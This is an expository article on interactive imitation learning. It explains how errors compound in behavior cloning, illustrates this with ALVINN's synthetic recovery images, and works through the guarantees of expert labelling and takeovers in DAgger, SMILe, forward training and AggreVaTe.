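# Interactive imitation learning and human takeovers as remedies for compounding agent errors

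## How a policy trained on demonstrations drifts, and how an expert can correct it

Imitation learning is a way of training a controller to copy a person or program that already does a task well. A computer records each of the demonstrator's observations together with the action that followed, and a training procedure fits a model to the records. Engineers use it when they can show a task more easily than they can write rules for it, as with steering a car from a camera image. Even a nearly perfect copy makes small mistakes, and in a task of many steps those mistakes lead to situations that the demonstrator never showed, where the copy performs worse. In interactive imitation learning, the demonstrator is asked for the right action in the situations the copy itself reaches.

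A policy is the rule, usually a trained model, that maps what a system observes to what it does next. The learner is the policy being trained, and the expert is the person, planner or stronger model whose actions it imitates. A state is the situation in which the policy acts. For a car, the state might be its position, heading and surroundings; for a language model working through a task, it is the whole history of the task so far. The horizon, written $T$ or $H$, is the number of steps in the task. A car that chooses a steering angle 25 times a second has a horizon of 1,500 for one minute of driving.

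Behavior cloning is the plainest form of imitation learning: supervised learning on recorded expert demonstrations and nothing else. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a compact statement of what is wrong with it. Write $\pi$ for the learner's policy, $\pi^*$ for the expert's, $d_\pi$ for the distribution of states that a policy $\pi$ visits, and $\ell(s,\pi)$ for the loss, a measure of how far $\pi$ departs from the expert in state $s$. Behavior cloning minimises

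$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s,\pi)],$$

the average loss over states the expert visits. The quantity that matters once the learner acts alone is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi}}[\ell(s,\pi)],$$

the average loss over states the learner visits. Only the subscript differs. Ordinary supervised learning can ignore the difference, because a model that mislabels one photograph does not change the next photograph. A policy's output does change its next input.

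Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, uses the outcomes of a policy's own actions to adjust it toward a higher total numerical reward. It does not need an expert's actions, but it does need a reward that measures the right thing. In a physical system, it also needs many real attempts, which take time, equipment and human supervision (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026, *Physical AI*).

### Half a metre off centre

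Suppose a car travels at 50 kilometres an hour down a straight road, steering from a forward camera that takes 25 images a second. Its policy learned by behavior cloning from several hours of careful human driving, in which the driver always stayed within about 20 centimetres of the middle of the lane.

On almost every image, the policy steers as the driver would have. Then a shadow crosses the road, the policy briefly steers slightly right, and the car ends up pointing one degree away from the lane, too small a change for a passenger to notice. At this speed, a one-degree error moves the car sideways by about 24 centimetres a second, so within one second it has reached the edge of the region the recordings cover. After two seconds, or about fifty images, it is half a metre right of centre.

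The correct action here is a gentle turn to the left, which any driver would make without thinking, but the recordings contain no example of it. The lane markings now sit in a different part of the image and more of the verge is visible. The network still returns a steering angle, but nothing in training constrained its output for images like this one. If it steers straight, the car keeps drifting. If the image resembles the start of a right-hand bend, it steers further right. Either way, the next image is further from the training data, and the car's offset grows from half a metre to a metre.

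Covariate shift is the difference between the states in the training data and the states the learner reaches when it acts. *ADAPS* (2019), a paper on simulation for autonomous driving, ranks it as the most critical drawback of imitation learning in that field. Compounding error is the growth of loss over a task that occurs because each mistake makes unfamiliar states, and therefore further mistakes, more likely. Covariate shift need not lead to compounding error. A policy that happened to steer back correctly from half a metre off course would have met states outside its data but incurred little extra loss.

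Testing a trained model on held-out recordings, the usual check, doesn't reveal the problem either. Those recordings come from the same careful driver as the training recordings, so a policy can score very well on them and still leave the road. To find out what happens half a metre off course, somebody has to let the policy drive or work out in advance where it will go.

### ALVINN and the shifted images

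Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which steered the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988) describes a version trained on 1,200 computer-generated road pictures. On new pictures of the same kind, its output was within two units of the correct one about 90 percent of the time, on a steering scale of 45 units from sharp left to sharp right. It also drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped to train the network on a real driver next, but he saw that it would need examples of returning to the road centre after a mistake as well as examples of accurate driving.

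Generating the pictures took about six hours of computer time, and multi-lane or off-road scenes would have needed a far more complex generator. By *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990), Pomerleau had switched to live training, with the current camera image as input and the person's current steering direction as the target. This was behavior cloning, done while the van moved. It had the weakness he had predicted, because a person who keeps to the middle of the road never demonstrates a recovery. A long straight stretch also filled the training set with near-identical images, which biased the network towards driving straight.

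Pomerleau (1992) explains in his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, why he rejected the obvious remedy of having the driver swerve on purpose and steer back. Someone would have to turn learning off while the driver swerved out and on again for the return, or the network would learn to swerve off the road too. The driver would also have to swerve in many different circumstances, which is slow and, in traffic, dangerous.

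He generated the missing views in software instead. Since he knew the camera's position relative to the ground, he could recompute each image as it would look from a van further left or right. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) creates 14 more images from each camera image, seven shifted to each side in steps of 0.25 metres. The thesis uses random shifts of up to 0.6 metres and rotations of up to six degrees.

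Each new image also needed a new steering direction, since the driver's own was right only for the van's real position. Pomerleau assumed that the driver was aiming at a point on the road centre, two to three seconds of travel ahead, and calculated the arc that would bring the displaced van to the same point. The radius of that arc is

$$r = \frac{l^2 + d^2}{2d},$$

where $l$ is the distance ahead and $d$ is the distance by which the van would miss the point if it drove straight on. For the car in the example, half a metre out and looking 32 metres ahead, the radius is about one kilometre, a barely perceptible turn. Pomerleau compared the rule with a 1981 study in which people driving at 50 kilometres an hour responded to a one-metre displacement with arcs of between 511 and 1,194 metres, and his rule's answer fell inside that range. In effect, a formula stood in for the expert in states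 that the expert never visited.

In the thesis, three networks drove 100 metres of a paved bicycle path after training on a separate stretch that ended in a long right turn. The network trained only on raw camera images soon drove off the right-hand side. With shifted images added, the van stayed on the path but averaged 28.9 centimetres right of centre, with a standard deviation of 62.7. The third network, which also kept a buffer of 200 earlier training patterns, averaged 2.7 centimetres with a standard deviation of 14.8. All three trained on the same total number of images, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

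The test is limited evidence about drift. It cannot separate the effects of missing recoveries and repetition, since no network had the buffer without the shifted images. Pomerleau attributed the raw-image network's failure to repetition, specifically the right turn at the end of its training. The test also covers only one short path. It does show that changing the mix of training images, without changing the amount, can determine whether the van stays on the road.

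Artificial states can also introduce artefacts. A shifted image has a blank strip at one edge, and Pomerleau first filled it by copying the nearest visible ground, which smeared the painted lines sideways. The length of the smear correlated closely with the correct steering direction, so the network learned to rely on it and drove poorly on real images, which had no smear. A more realistic way of filling the strip cut steering error on 100 test images by 37 percent. Data from states the learner actually reached cannot contain this kind of flaw.

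The shifts also covered only the van's position and heading. One network trained on a dirt road with a ditch on its right swerved from side to side when the van drove the other way, because its steering relied on the ditch. Another came to rely on a patch of roadside grass, and its average steering error more than doubled on images where a guardrail replaced the grass. Passing cars caused the same problem because a four-minute training run contains few or none. *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving* describes further augmentation that modelled such rare scenes.

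Robohub's *DART noise injection for robust imitation learning*, a much later article, presents ALVINN as the textbook failure, a car that drifts to the roadside and cannot recover because nobody collected data there. This describes the problem fairly but omits the remedy that Pomerleau had published by 1990. That remedy was limited because it required someone to know in advance which mistakes the learner would make and to have a formula for the right response to each. Road geometry supplies both for a van slightly off centre, but nothing comparable exists for a robot hand that has half-dropped a cup.

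### Labelling and taking over

The alternative is to let the learner act and have a live expert supply the right action in whatever states it reaches. This produces on-policy data, meaning data from states the learner reached by its own actions, so nobody has to guess those states in advance. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey, distinguishes corrective feedback, which shows the learner how to act better, from evaluative feedback, which only rates its performance. Labelling and taking over are both corrective, but they differ in who controls the system during data collection.

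With labelling, the learner keeps control and the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reaches. The DAgger algorithm, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, gathers its data this way. The expert must repeatedly judge the right action without carrying it out or feeling its effect. A human driver, for example, has to turn a steering wheel that doesn't control the car. This is difficult for people but not for a computer planner. Ross and colleagues used a near-optimal planner as the expert for Super Mario Bros. and a human for a kart-racing game.

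In a takeover, the expert assumes control while the learner is acting, and the system records what the expert does from then on. The expert must watch the whole time, recognise trouble early and act at once. There may be little time to react, because a vehicle at 50 miles an hour covers nearly 75 feet a second, as Pomerleau noted. But the expert can steer naturally, because the wheel moves the car, and can prevent a crash, which an expert who only labels the learner's states cannot do.

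The two methods also produce different training data from the same drift. When the car drifts half a metre to the right over fifty images, a labelling expert marks each image with a slight left turn, so the data include corrections at 10 centimetres, 20 centimetres and so on. If the learner keeps drifting, the labels continue into the ditch, where they may have little value. A driver who takes over at half a metre provides none of those fifty corrections. The change of control marks where recording should start, and the recording shows the car returning to the centre, which is what Pomerleau wanted from deliberate swerves. But only the first recorded state came from the learner's own actions. The rest depend on how the expert drove, and a learner trying to recover by itself might pass through others.

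The fifty images before the takeover are harder to interpret. The driver may not have intervened because the steering was acceptable, or because they had not yet noticed a problem. Researchers have treated such stretches in several ways, and the choice affects what a policy learns from the same hour of supervision.

Handovers can be human-gated, meaning the person decides when to take over, or learner-gated, meaning the learning system asks for help when it estimates that its uncertainty or risk is high. Gao and colleagues describe the options as trade-offs among coverage, safety and expert effort. They add that corrections help only if they are accurate and cover the failures that matter. An expert who steers badly, or who takes over only in easy places, will produce plenty of on-policy data without improving the policy much.

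### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Mathematical proofs can show how fast loss may grow with the horizon, and how much an expert's labels can slow that growth, for every task that satisfies their assumptions. They do not establish whether a particular robot satisfies those assumptions. Gao and colleagues observe that DAgger's improved bounds assume that some policy can achieve a low loss at the visited states, and do not guarantee performance from a finite amount of data.

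Simulators allow controlled comparisons that were not possible on the bicycle path. A researcher can run the same race many times, change one thing at a time, and use a planner as an expert that answers every query consistently and without tiring. The results show how the algorithm performs under nearly ideal supervision, but not how much a distracted person's corrections would help. Robot experiments use human experts, who react slowly and judge imperfectly, and real objects that may break. They can show that corrections help on a physical task, but each trial takes human time, so they usually cover few tasks.

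Records of disengagements, the switches of an autonomous vehicle from automated to manual driving, cover far more ordinary traffic than any laboratory, but they have no control group. The disengagement rate may fall because the policy improved, the roads were easier or the drivers' habits changed, so the records alone cannot establish that training on takeovers caused the drop. That requires an experiment comparing a policy retrained on the takeovers with one trained without them.

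For software agents, which write code or operate a computer over many steps, the expert is often a stronger model, which can label far more states than a person could. Experiments with such experts can test whether drift and correction work the same way when the state is a growing text history and the actions are commands, but not how well a human supervisor would do in the model's place. Some commands, such as deleting the only copy of a file, also cause damage that no expert could correct afterward.

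## Theory: why errors compound and what DAgger guarantees

Ross and Bagnell gave the standard mathematical account of compounding error in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). They showed that the performance gap between behavior cloning and the expert can grow with the square of the horizon, and proposed two training methods in which control passes gradually from the expert to the learner. A year later, Ross and colleagues improved on both methods with DAgger, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) still presents as the extension of behavior cloning designed for covariate shift.

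In both papers, a task lasts $T$ steps, and action $a$ in state $s$ has a cost $C(s,a)$ between 0 and 1. Write $d^t_\pi$ for the distribution of states at step $t$ when policy $\pi$ has chosen every action so far. The average of these distributions over the $T$ steps is $d_\pi$. The total expected cost of $\pi$ is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^t_\pi}[C(s,\pi(s))] ,$$

which can never exceed $T$. The learner must choose its policy from a class $\Pi$, for example all neural networks of a certain shape. It may never observe the costs. It observes the expert's actions, so training minimises a loss $\ell(s,\pi)$ that is 1 where the learner's action differs from the expert's and 0 where they agree, or some smoother function that is never smaller than this. The average of the loss is $\epsilon$, and much of the theory depends on which states go into that average.

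### Where the square comes from

For behavior cloning, $\epsilon$ is the average loss on states the expert visits, and the guarantee is

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon .$$

To derive it, compare two runs of the task. In one, the expert acts for the first $t-1$ steps and the learner does the rest. In the other, the expert also takes step $t$ before handing over. Both runs reach step $t$ in a state that the expert visits. If the learner would choose the expert's action there, the two runs have the same expected cost. If it would choose differently, the learner finishes the two runs from different states. There is no guarantee on how well it does from either state, so the gap in expected cost can be as large as the number of steps left, which is at most $T$.

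If the learner and expert disagree at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon_t$, the gap between the two runs is at most $T\epsilon_t$ on average. Repeating the comparison for every $t$ from 1 to $T$ converts a run by the learner alone into a run by the expert alone, so the total gap is at most $T(\epsilon_1 + \dots + \epsilon_T)$. This equals $T^2\epsilon$ because the $\epsilon_t$ average to $\epsilon$. One factor of $T$ comes from the $T$ steps at which the learner can make a mistake, and the other from the up to $T$ steps a mistake can affect if the learner never recovers.

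With $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 10. If mistakes did not affect later inputs, the expected number would be $T\epsilon = 0.1$. The bound is uninformative once $\epsilon$ reaches $1/T$, because a policy can make at most $T$ mistakes in $T$ steps. For one minute of driving at 25 images a second, the network would have to match the driver on more than 1,499 of every 1,500 images before the bound ruled out a mistake on every image.

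A small example in Janson's (2024) lecture slides, *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, shows that real losses can be this large. A task starts in state $s_0$. The correct action leads to $s_1$, where the expert stays and earns a reward of 1 on each remaining step. The wrong action leads to $s_2$, which gives no reward. The learner always acts correctly in $s_1$, but in $s_0$ it takes the wrong action with probability $T\epsilon$, which is 0.1 for the numbers above. In $s_2$ it always chooses an action that keeps it there. The expert would act differently in $s_2$ but never goes there, so the recordings contain no example of what to do in that state.

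Along the expert's path, this learner errs with probability 0.1 on one step in a hundred, so its average error is 0.001. Its expected loss is $0.1 \times 99 = 9.9$, almost exactly the bound. The loss is this high because all of the error falls on the earliest step and the learner never returns to the expert's path. In Ross and Bagnell's 2010 example, the learner similarly incurs the full loss $T$ with probability $T\epsilon$.

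Matti Kääriäinen had found the same growth in sequence prediction in 2006. In his example, a model trained to predict each output from the correct previous one makes

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

mistakes on average when it has to use its own previous outputs instead. The formula matches a sequence of two symbols in which one mistake flips everything after it until another mistake flips it back. For $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$ it gives about 4.7 mistakes, roughly half of the worst case but 47 times what the model's error rate in training would suggest.

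*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses a driving example to show how a low average error can hide this kind of behavior. A car's policy receives its own previous action as an input. Human drivers who are braking now were nearly always braking a moment ago, so a policy that repeats the last action scores very well on recordings of human driving. Once that policy brakes by mistake, it keeps braking.

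### Forward training and SMILe

The derivation above had to let the learner finish both runs because the learner's error rate was known only on the expert's states. Ross and Bagnell's two methods train the learner on states it reaches itself.

Forward training learns a separate policy for each time step. Attia and Dayan (2018), in *Global overview of Imitation Learning*, describe it as a loop that starts with $T$ policies that all query the expert. In round 1, the expert performs the task, and supervised learning fits policy 1 to the expert's actions at step 1. In round 2, policy 1 takes the first step and the expert continues. Policy 2 then learns from the expert's actions in the states that occur at step 2, including those that followed a mistake by policy 1. Round $i$ uses the policies learned for steps 1 to $i-1$ and fits policy $i$ in the same way.

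Each policy therefore faces the same distribution of states in use as it did in training. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, calls this a simple fix and notes that later policies can learn to recover from earlier errors by copying the expert's recoveries. The method is rarely practical. The one-minute drive would need 1,500 policies trained one after another, and if training stopped halfway, the expert would have to drive the second half.

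SMILe, short for Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning, produces a single controller that works at any step. It begins with a policy that always follows the expert. In each round, it runs the current controller, records the expert's action in every state reached, trains a new policy on those records, and moves a little probability from the expert to the new policy. After $n$ rounds with a mixing rate $\alpha$, the controller is

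$$\pi_n = (1-\alpha)^n \pi^* + \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{n} (1-\alpha)^{j-1}\hat\pi_j ,$$

where $\hat\pi_j$ is the policy from round $j$. At each step, the controller picks one of these at random, with the weights shown. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the expert chooses 90 percent of actions after one round and about 12 percent after twenty. To finish, SMILe removes the expert's share and scales up the rest.

The small steps keep each round's states close to those of the previous round, but they are also the main weakness because they require many rounds. The near-linear guarantee needs $\alpha$ of order $1/T^2$ and on the order of $T^2 \log T$ rounds, or roughly 46,000 for $T = 100$, ignoring constants. The finished controller also keeps the poor policies from early rounds and may use one of them at any step, which Ross and colleagues give as a reason it can be unstable.

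### DAgger, line by line

DAgger keeps SMILe's repeated interaction with the expert but merges the data instead of the policies.

```
D ← empty dataset
π̂_1 ← any policy in Π
for i = 1 to N:
    π_i ← at each step, the expert with probability β_i, otherwise π̂_i
    run π_i for T steps, one or more times
    D_i ← each state visited, with the expert's action for it
    D ← D together with D_i
    π̂_{i+1} ← the policy in Π that fits D best
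return the best of the policies π̂_i on validation
```

The mixing weight $\beta_i$ sets how often the expert's action controls the system during data collection. The labels always come from the expert, whatever the value of $\beta_i$. Ross and colleagues usually set $\beta_1 = 1$, so the first round is ordinary demonstration and the choice of $\hat\pi_1$ does not matter. In later rounds, some expert control can help, because a poor early policy may spend most of its time in states that a better one would never visit. Ross and colleagues allow a schedule such as $\beta_i = p^{\,i-1}$, with $p$ between 0 and 1, and require only that the average of the $\beta_i$ tends to zero over the rounds. The simplest schedule uses the expert in round 1 and the learner alone after that, and they report that it often works best.

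Expert control during data collection weakens the guarantee, because the data then come from a mixture of the expert and the learner instead of the learner alone. Even at $\beta_i = 0.01$, the expert acts at least once in 63 percent of 100-step runs. The guarantee therefore includes a penalty for rounds with a large $\beta_i$. For $T = 100$ and a loss of at most 1, halving $\beta_i$ every round adds about $17/N$ to the bound on average loss, while ending expert control after round 1 adds $2/N$.

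Retraining on all of $D$ means that each new policy must still handle the states that earlier policies reached. A car that has just learned to steer back from the right-hand edge still trains on the left-hand edge. Retraining can also produce a policy worse than the one before it, which is why the last line selects one. The guarantee covers only the best policy, or a controller that draws one of the policies at random at the start of each run and keeps it to the end. Choosing the best policy requires running the candidates, because "best" means the lowest loss on the states that a policy itself visits. Choosing by accuracy on held-out demonstrations would bring back the original problem. Bagnell writes that, in practice, taking the final policy is often simplest and good enough.

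### What "no regret" adds

The reason why this procedure should produce a good policy comes from online learning, the study of learners that must commit to a choice in each round before they see how that round will score it. Regret is the difference between the average loss of the choices made and the average loss of the best single choice in hindsight. Write $\ell_i$ for the loss function of round $i$, and $L(\pi)$ for the loss of one fixed policy $\pi$ averaged over all $N$ rounds. An algorithm has no regret if the difference is at most some $\gamma_N$ that shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows:

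$$\frac{\ell_1(\hat\pi_1) + \dots + \ell_N(\hat\pi_N)}{N} \;\le\; \min_{\pi\in\Pi} L(\pi) + \gamma_N .$$

The loss functions $\ell_i$ may change arbitrarily from round to round, and an adversary may even choose them. DAgger relies on this because each new policy changes the states on which the next loss is computed. If we ignore mixing with the expert, $\ell_i(\pi)$ in Ross and colleagues' analysis is the average loss of $\pi$ on the states that $\hat\pi_i$ visits.

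Now put $\hat\pi_i$ into its own loss function. The result, $\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)$, is the loss of $\hat\pi_i$ on the states that $\hat\pi_i$ itself visits, which is exactly what behavior cloning could not control. Write $\epsilon_N$ for the average loss of the single policy in $\Pi$ that does best on the states from all rounds. The definition of no regret then gives

$$\min_i\, \ell_i(\hat\pi_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat\pi_i) \;\le\; \epsilon_N + \gamma_N .$$

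The smallest of $N$ numbers cannot exceed their average, so at least one policy in the sequence has a loss of at most $\epsilon_N + \gamma_N$ on the states it visits. In Bagnell's summary, either the growing dataset becomes too hard for any policy in the class to fit, or a good policy appears along the way.

Fitting the best policy to all past data is an online algorithm called Follow-The-Leader. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere by at least some fixed amount, the algorithm has no regret and $\gamma_N$ falls roughly as $1/N$. Bagnell lists linear predictors, kernel machines and Gaussian processes among the settings with formal results. For neural networks, the argument motivates the method but does not prove that it works, though he reports that it works remarkably well in practice outside the formal conditions.

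The theory also requires far more rounds than are used in practice. With unlimited data in each round, the number of rounds $N$ must grow nearly in proportion to $T$. With a fixed number of runs per round, the basic version of the theorem requires $N$ of order $T^2\log(1/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability. For $T = 100$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 30,000 rounds, ignoring constants, whereas Ross and colleagues ran twenty in their 2011 game experiments. A sharper analysis may reduce the order to $T$, but neither bound is a practical estimate of how much labelling is needed.

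### Replacing the learner one step at a time

Ross and colleagues relate the learner's loss on its own states to its task cost through $u$, the largest extra cost that a single wrong action can add if the expert acts from then on. This quantity measures recoverability, and a small $u$ means that the expert can recover from any single mistake at little extra cost.

Let $\pi_{1:t}$ be the policy that follows the learner for $t$ steps and the expert afterwards. In a three-step task with L for learner and E for expert, the sequence from $\pi_{1:3}$ to $\pi_{1:0}$ is LLL, LLE, LEE, EEE. The total difference in cost between the learner and the expert is the sum of the differences between neighbours:

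$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi_{1:t}) - J(\pi_{1:t-1})\big] .$$

Two neighbours differ only in who takes step $t$. Both reach that step through the learner's actions, so the state comes from $d^t_\pi$. After it, the expert finishes both runs. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the expert to the end. Each difference is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^t_\pi}\big[Q^*(s,\pi(s)) - Q^*(s,\pi^*(s))\big] .$$

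This is zero wherever the learner and the expert agree, and at most $u$ wherever they disagree. Summing over the steps gives

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon ,$$

with $\epsilon$ now the average loss on the learner's states. The behavior-cloning proof made the same kind of swap in the opposite order. There, the expert led up to step $t$ and an unreliable learner finished, so a mistake could cost up to $T$. Here the learner leads and the expert finishes, so a mistake costs at most $u$.

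For DAgger, $\epsilon_N$ replaces $\epsilon$, and the regret adds a term that is constant when the number of rounds is of order $uT$ and shrinks with more rounds. The table omits this term and uses an error rate of 0.001 throughout.

| Steps $T$ | Behavior cloning, $T^2\epsilon$ | DAgger, $uT\epsilon$ with $u=2$ | DAgger, $uT\epsilon$ with $u=T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.2 | 10 |
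| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 |

At 100 steps, DAgger's bound is 50 times smaller if $u = 2$ and no smaller at all if $u = 100$.

The two bounds in the table use error rates from different states, so their values of $\epsilon$ are not interchangeable. In the three-state example, suppose the expert can return from $s_2$ to $s_1$ in one step and no single mistake raises its total cost by more than 1, so that $u = 1$. The cloned learner errs on 0.1 percent of the expert's states but on 10 percent of its own, since in one run out of ten it gets every step wrong. Putting 0.1 into $uT\epsilon$ gives 10, the same as the behavior-cloning bound, so measuring the cloned learner's error on its own states does not improve its bound.

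In a DAgger round, the learner reaches $s_2$ in about a tenth of its runs, and the expert labels that state with the action that leads back. After retraining on these labels, the learner loses one unit of reward in those runs instead of 99, even if its first step never improves. Its expected loss falls from 9.9 to 0.1. Its error on the states it visits falls to 0.001, so $uT\epsilon$ is also 0.1.

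A learner trained with DAgger may have a higher error rate on its own states than a cloned learner has on the expert's, because its states are more varied. With $T = 100$ and $u = 2$, DAgger still has the better guarantee as long as its error rate is less than 50 times the cloned learner's. Secondary sources sometimes confuse the two error rates. Attia and Dayan state the $uT\epsilon$ result with the error measured on the expert's states. The three-state learner is a counterexample to that version, which would limit its loss to 0.1 when its actual loss is 9.9.

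Both formulas are worst-case bounds, so DAgger's smaller bound does not prove that it beats behavior cloning on a particular task. Newer analyses also narrow the gap between the two methods' bounds.

### What the guarantee assumes

DAgger needs an expert who can give the right action at any time, in any state the learner reaches. The lecture slides *Interactive IL* identify this as the key assumption of the setting. Even twenty rounds of ten 100-step runs require 20,000 labels.

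DAgger also needs a policy class containing a policy that closely matches the expert on the collected states, or $\epsilon_N$ will be large. The class may lack such a policy because the expert sees something the learner cannot, or because the model is too simple. Spencer and colleagues use the same condition to separate three cases. In one, the class contains the expert's policy, so enough demonstrations can drive the error to zero and behavior cloning suffices. In another, the class does not contain the expert's policy and the learner reaches states the expert never visits, so quadratic growth in error is unavoidable without further access to the expert.

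In the intermediate case, the expert occasionally visits every state that the learner reaches. Spencer and colleagues show that if the learner visits no state more than $k$ times as often as the expert does, the extra cost of behavior cloning is at most the smaller of $kuT\epsilon$ and $T^2\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ still measured on the expert's states. For $k = 10$, $u = 2$ and the usual values of $T$ and $\epsilon$, the bound is 2 instead of 10. They speculate that such tasks are fairly common, and they propose using a simulator to reweight old demonstrations instead of asking the expert again.

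Attia and Dayan describe a 2012 variant of DAgger in which a coach sometimes labels a state with an action that is nearly as good as the expert's best and easier for the current learner to copy. The guarantee has the same form, but the error is measured against these easier actions.

The early policies must also be safe to run. DAgger starts running $\hat\pi_2$ after a single round of demonstrations, when it may be little better than the cloned policy that drove the car off the road. The theorem's bound applies only to the policy that the algorithm returns, not to the damage done while collecting data. A large $\beta_i$ makes early rounds safer, but the learner can still take a dangerous action on the steps it controls. *How to Guide Your Learner* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) raises this problem for human experts, who have to give labels without being fully in control.

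### When a mistake cannot be undone

The remaining assumption, that $u$ is small, holds if the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps and return to roughly the situation it would otherwise have been in. Ross and colleagues show that if the influence of the past decays exponentially at rate $r$, then $u$ is of order $1/(1-e^{-r})$. This is about 2.5 for a rate of 0.5 per step and about 100 for a rate of 0.01, so on a 100-step task DAgger loses its advantage in the system with slower decay.

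An irreversible action is the extreme case. If $s_2$ in the three-state example is a ravine that no action leads out of, a wrong first step adds 99 to the loss even if the expert takes over immediately, so $u = 99$. DAgger still visits $s_2$ and collects the expert's labels there, but the labels are useless because every action has the same result. If the learner keeps its 10 percent chance of a wrong first step, its expected loss stays at 9.9, even if it learns to agree with the expert perfectly in the ravine. Its error on its own states would then be only 0.001, but $uT\epsilon$ would be 9.9.

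This is also why the choice of cost function matters. If it counts only disagreements with the expert, one wrong action adds exactly one disagreement, so $u$ is never more than 1, however dangerous the task. The linear guarantee on disagreements always holds, but it extends to crashes only when the expert can recover.

The bound can be too pessimistic because it uses the worst case. In the proof, the sum of expected differences in $Q^*$ is exact, and $u$ enters only when the largest possible difference replaces the actual ones. Suppose one disagreement in a hundred adds 100 to the total cost and the others add 2 each. The average is about 3, so with $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$ the true extra cost is about 0.3, while the bound with $u = 100$ is 10. An irreversible action therefore does less harm than the bound implies if the learner seldom takes it.

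Liu and colleagues use this in their method, AdapMen. They note that the usual assumption of small $u$ often fails where risks are high, and they have the expert take over only when the learner's proposed action would cost more than some threshold $p$. Their bound on the extra cost is $pT + \delta T^2\epsilon$, where $\delta$ is the fraction of steps with a takeover and $\epsilon$ is the error on the states recorded during takeovers. With $p = 0.002$, $\delta = 0.05$ and the usual numbers, the bound is 0.7. It is linear in $T$ only if costly proposals are very rare, so the method replaces an assumption about the task with one about how often the learner proposes a disastrous action. The takeover rule also requires an estimate of the expert's $Q^*$.

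### AggreVaTe: learning from the cost of actions

DAgger's training treats all disagreements with the expert as equal. In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2014) show how this could go badly wrong with the example of a car near a cliff edge. If the car drives over, the expert's advice from then on is to go straight, which is very easy to imitate. A learner that can't copy the expert everywhere might therefore achieve its lowest average loss by driving over the cliff at once.

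Their alternative, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), trains on the cost that follows an action. For each run, the algorithm picks a random time $t$. The learner acts until then, an exploratory action $a$ follows at step $t$, and the expert controls the rest of the task. In effect, each run contains a takeover at a random moment. The run gives one training example, made up of the state at step $t$, the time $t$, the action $a$ and the total cost from step $t$ onward. A simple way to use the data is to train a model to predict the cost and let the policy choose the action with the lowest prediction. As in DAgger, each round adds its data to all the earlier data, and the algorithm returns the policy that performs best on validation.

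In the ravine version of the example, a wrong first step would enter the data with a cost of 99, and a harmless slip elsewhere with a cost near zero. A policy that can't avoid every mistake therefore learns to avoid the first one. The guarantee is

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T\,[\epsilon_{\text{class}} + \epsilon_{\text{regret}}] + O\!\left(\frac{Q_{\max}T\log T}{\alpha N}\right),$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ is the average extra cost of the best policy in the class compared with the best available actions, $\epsilon_{\text{regret}}$ is the regret, $Q_{\max}$ is the largest cost that can remain under the expert, and $\alpha$ controls how fast the expert's share of control falls. The final term vanishes as $N$ grows. There is no $u$ because the price of each mistake is already inside $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$. If no policy in the class can do better than a 10 percent chance of falling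 into the ravine, $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ is 0.099 and the bound is 9.9 again. AggreVaTe helps a learner decide which mistakes to avoid, but it doesn't make an irreversible one any cheaper.

AggreVaTe also needs much more interaction than DAgger. A 100-step run gives DAgger 100 labels but AggreVaTe only one example, so Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first and refining the result with AggreVaTe. Trying an exploratory action near a real cliff could mean driving over the edge, so they let the expert estimate the cost instead, and argue that even a crude estimate may improve the policy.

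A further weakness arises when the expert is much more skilled than any policy the learner could adopt. In Ross and Bagnell's example, two roads lead to the same place, a short, narrow one between cliffs and a longer, safer one. The expert drives the narrow road without trouble, so the recorded costs favour it. The learner therefore takes the narrow road and falls, although it could have managed the long one. Ross and Bagnell also analyse the reverse arrangement, in which the expert's states provide the starting points and the learner finishes each run, so that the costs reflect the learner's own ability. The guarantee for this arrangement is strong only relative to policies that visit much the same states as the expert, which excludes a policy that takes the long road.

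## Theory: when asking the expert beats collecting more demonstrations

The bounds $T^2\epsilon$ and $uT\epsilon$ take the learner's error rate as given. The choice between more demonstrations and a live expert also depends on how much data it takes to reach that error rate, and this changes the comparison. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyzes this for general policy classes and concludes that interaction has no general advantage over behavior cloning when the class contains the expert's policy and the learner uses the same parameters at every step. Later papers reach different conclusions by changing how they count the expert's effort, how reliable the expert is, what the learner can represent, or whether the actions are continuous.

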